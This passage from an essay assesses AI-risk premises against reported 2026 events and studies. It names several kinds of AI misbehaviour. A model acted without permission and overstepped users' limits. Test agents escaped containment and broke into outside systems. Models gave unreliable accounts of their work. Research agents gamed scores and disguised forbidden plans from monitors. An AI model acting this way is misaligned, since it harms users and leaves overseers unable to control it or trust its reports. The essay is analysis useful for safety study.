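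The premise that AI progress will be gradual has held so far. But it also covers the period when AI does most AI research, which has not begun. Gradual progress can also have abrupt consequences. An agent that improves a little each month can go within a few months from failing to break into real computer systems to succeeding.

### Tractable alignment

Carlsmith's higher estimate implied less confidence that alignment is tractable, and by 2025 he thought that no company had an adequate plan. Anthropic's safety reports give the best case that it is tractable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, rates the company's earlier model Claude Fable 5 as "very low alignment risk" and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Carlsmith's third step supposed that models at some level would be both dangerous and attractive to deploy. By Anthropic's account,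 these two models, the most capable it sells to the general public, are attractive to deploy but not yet dangerous.

The rating has nevertheless crept upward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rates the model's risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. The company also rated Opus 4.8's risk as very low, but higher than that of models before Claude Mythos Preview, whose release it held back for several months. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his post *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment methods are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk goes up even while each report sounds calm. He adds that the absence of a disaster is only modest evidence of safety, since risk can keep rising before any disaster happens.

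A rating like this is a company's judgement of its own product. It also combines how likely a model is to misbehave with how much damage it could do, so a low rating can reflect limited abilities as well as good aims. Anthropic itself did not think its methods were ready for the next model. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company had put off training it because it wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

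OpenAI's experience is worse for the premise. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It would carry on without asking permission and use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) that for anything concerning safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

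This resembles Cotra's 2022 story more closely than anything moderate optimists predicted. She had argued that training which rewards results would also reward a model for overstepping whenever that helped. OpenAI had been training against what it calls laziness, where a model stops before the job is done, and Jain said it was hard to teach an agent to push through obstacles without also teaching it to push through limits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions, and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. If the cause is that the model learned to do whatever scores well, more training of this kind may only make the problem harder to detect.

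The case is partly hopeful, because testers found the fault and the model did not look attractive enough to ship, as Carlsmith hoped would happen. The model was also cutting corners on work people had given it, which is a long way from seizing power. But a moderate optimist in 2021 could expect fifty years of research to make models more honest as they became more capable, and one leading company's newest model was less honest instead. OpenAI had already written, in an earlier report on misalignment, that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The premise is weakened. Alignment methods work well enough for companies to sell useful models, but neither company claims that they will work for future ones.

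### Visible warnings

Karnofsky weakened this premise in February 2026 when he admitted that tests for dangerous abilities had been inconclusive, but events in the rest of the year supported it. Carlsmith had expected a good number of alarming episodes before any that did damage on the scale of a trillion dollars, and those episodes occurred.

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures by date. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engadget reports later discoveries about OpenAI's agents, including access to Australia's public health insurance system and more than 50 cases of posting users'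 images to photo-sharing sites. Companies that wanted to hide every failure would not have made such embarrassing admissions.

The way the warnings surfaced is less encouraging. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, about a week before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. Anthropic found its cases by going back through 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed its May incidents in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. When unidentified agents tried to break into a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce thought the tactics looked like those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempt to them. OpenAI said it might find more incidents as it reviewed what its models had done. A warning that comes four months late still counts, but Carlsmith's argument assumed that people could switch off a misbehaving system when they saw it misbehave,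 and in these cases the misbehaviour was often over before anyone knew.

These episodes are also better evidence about containment than about the agents' aims. The agents were trying to complete assignments, and most of the fixes involve stronger containment. The list would not include the failure Carlsmith and Cotra feared most, a model that behaves well because it knows it is being watched. It does show that the models of 2026 were not good at hiding. Karnofsky's imaginary employees argued over what a falling number of incidents meant. That argument has not yet arisen at OpenAI, because its newest model was more deceptive than the one before.

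Much depends on whether people can still read what models are thinking. Many current systems write out their reasoning before they act. In the study of automated researchers described below, monitors caught AI agents planning to mislead a reviewer because the agents wrote the plan down. However, OpenAI's statement about unsolved problems covers monitoring as well as alignment, and according to the study, its agents were not trying hard to escape notice. If an agent stopped writing such plans down, monitors could not tell from its written reasoning whether it had stopped making them.

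This premise has survived and is better supported now than in 2021. The support applies to clumsy systems, which are also the kind Carlsmith expected to give warnings.

### Corrective response

Warnings help only if people act on them. Carlsmith gave a 60% chance that people would contain even a very large failure, but Karnofsky later rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten. The pessimistic view looked right in early 2026, after Anthropic dropped its commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, a change Karnofsky had led.

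The response after the summer was stronger than that would have suggested. OpenAI shelved a finished model. After one of its agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and, Digital Trends reports, also halted training, testing and use of its most capable systems wherever they could operate tools. Florida's attorney general asked a state court to bar the company from training new models without independent oversight. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model until January at the earliest. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) added that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

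Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. This is closer to what a moderate optimist hoped for than a panicked recall would be, because the company acted before a failure of its own. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The company trains sensitive models on isolated computers so that their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to steal. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

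Amodei also wants a law, because he thinks that voluntary steps by individual companies are not enough. Under the principles he proposes for American legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks before training a model, and before using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that is too dangerous.
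- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would apply to using AI to build its successors.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded within hours with their own proposal, to set flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

Critics find this unconvincing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, in the risk factors of its filing to go public. Eleven days after its shares began trading, the same delay became a news story about safety. The shares rose about 7% that morning, though a stock index was adding the company the same day. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Fable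 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The blogger also doubts a new rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, because the company decides which research counts.

These objections suggest the delay was smaller than the headlines implied, but they don't show that there was none. As the blogger concedes, a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic very probably postponed something. It had also held back Mythos Preview from February to June, which a company interested only in sales would not have done. By Amodei's account, this lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months.

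A more serious problem is that the delay is so short. The Epoch index rose by about one point a month between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, so six weeks amounts to a little over one point, about the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Smaller research projects inside Anthropic continued during the delay and will make up for some of the lost progress. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of how much ground Anthropic loses, and the closeness of the race also explains why no company will do much more alone.

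The premise of a corrective response has weakened. People reacted faster and more seriously than climate policy gave Carlsmith reason to expect, and several gave something up to do so. But nearly everything so far has been voluntary, short, easy to reverse and left mostly to the companies' own judgement. Carlsmith had hoped for recalls, laws and international agreements. As of December 2026, the strongest proposals had not been adopted.

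### Help from AI in safety research

The revisions made this premise more important, because Carlsmith's 2025 plan rested mainly on it. It is also the premise with the most direct experimental evidence.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do one kind of alignment research unaided. They chose ten known failures, including deception, seeking power, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, they had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix a small, freely available language model that showed it. The agents read a shared survey of earlier work. Each then proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents shared their scores with each other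 and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The experimenters combined three to five benchmarks so that the total was zero if even one of them did not improve. Agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, use the test questions, or make the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The experimenters also hid one more benchmark from the agents.

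The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in most cases the improvement carried over to longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the gains were partial, and in runs aimed at the habit of giving in to users, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

The experimenters also paid 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference across 30 runs with one and 30 without. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

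That comparison favours the agents. The people had up to eight hours and submitted their ideas once, without seeing any results, while the agents' number is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck alone would raise it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the finding as a division of labour in which people choose what to measure and agents search for methods. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but the team published the code and benchmarks.

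A smaller test is directly relevant to the premise, because the plan is for weaker systems to align stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix the same ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch index. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 got the early version to 65% on an automated audit of those failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The result is less remarkable than it sounds, because the early version had already had some alignment training and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that measured the result.

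The agents also cheated, and monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, in one case assuring itself that "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the 39 became a reported result. The rate is low, but the agents and the monitor that confirmed the cheating were all Opus 4.8, so the figure includes only cheating that the model can recognise in copies of itself. The experiment doesn't test Karnofsky's 2022 worry about models that monitor one another, because these copies had no reason to cover for each other.

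All ten failures already had benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research lacks them. Some of the tasks are vague, and people find it hard to tell a good answer from a bad one. The paper warns that even without any sabotage, an AI honestly doing its best could produce research with systematic errors that neither the humans nor the other agents notice. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that a model was aligned because it looked aligned.

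Chen and colleagues accept the point and say their results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. They add that the most important failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, in which case each experiment would take far longer than half an hour, and alignment research may improve more slowly than the systems it is supposed to keep safe. There are also no benchmarks for failures that nobody has seen yet.

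This premise has not been tested on the kind of work that moderate optimism depends on. AI can already search for fixes to a known and measurable fault, more cheaply than people and perhaps better. Carlsmith's plan depends on AI making fast progress on questions where nobody yet knows how to grade the answers.

### The optimists who did not move

Some people never accepted the higher estimates. In 2021 Ben Garfinkel thought that developers might find it easy to train power-seeking away, and David Thorstad doubted that AI would tend to seek power. Nothing that happened in 2026 refutes either view outright. The models that broke into other people's systems behaved more like over-eager employees than conquerors, since they were trying to finish jobs that people had given them.

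But over-eagerness fits the first step of Carlsmith's argument, which assumes only that power is useful for almost any objective. An agent that, to do well in a test, takes access nobody gave it has acted on that principle in a small way. Garfinkel and Carlsmith disagree about whether it would do the same with more at stake, and the incidents make Carlsmith's view somewhat more likely.

Amodei is a different kind of optimist. He leads a company that has warned about AI for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, including how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make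 the risk very small. He also considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

Eli Lifland, whose 2022 review of Carlsmith's report put the risk at 30%, replied the next day for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He agrees that the risk could become very small but thinks this would take many years of slower development. He does not believe that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research. America's lead over China is far shorter than the time he thinks necessary, so making the risk very small probably requires an agreement between the two countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one, and resume, slowly, only if the talks failed.

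Mowshowitz (2026) has a simpler complaint. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that things will go well if everybody does their job.

Amodei is right that the risk is not a fixed number, and Carlsmith would agree, since his credences on alignment and on society's response are partly guesses about what people will choose. But a forecaster can't assume that people will choose well. Anthropic controls only its own choices, and by Amodei's account the leading American companies are a few months apart, with Chinese ones rarely more than a year behind. Anyone who doesn't control all of these companies has to treat the others' choices as uncertain. Someone could accept both Amodei's "very small", which describes the risk careful people could achieve, and the 5% and 10% estimates, which described the risk given what people would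 probably do.

A last group thinks the whole alarm is a sales technique. The blogger at Tech Trenches writes that companies have been calling their products terrifying and asking for regulation since 2019, and that only the company is new this time. Companies do gain from sounding responsible, but that explains their press releases better than it explains the incidents. Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself, and Google admitted to its own only when a newspaper asked.

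### The six premises in December 2026

| Premise | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long runway | Nine in ten executives report no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment | Computation needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, against about 6-fold at Cotra's assumed rate | Fallen |
| Gradual progress | Capability still rises steadily with computation, and AI's gains to AI research look too small to sustain themselves | The estimates are loose enough to reverse that answer, and AI's share of research is growing fast | Standing |
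| Tractable alignment | Anthropic rates the alignment risk of its public models as very low | OpenAI's newest model was more deceptive than the one before it, and both companies say that present methods are not enough for what comes next | Weakened |
| Visible warnings | Four companies disclosed break-ins by their models in one summer, long before any catastrophe | Some came to light months late, and a model good at hiding would not appear among them | Standing |
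| Corrective response | OpenAI shelved a finished model, and Anthropic delayed training the next one without an incident to force it | The steps are short, voluntary and hard for outsiders to check | Weakened |
| Help from AI in safety research | Agents beat 28 researchers' ideas for fixing known alignment failures | All of those failures already had benchmarks, and the hardest questions have none | Untested |
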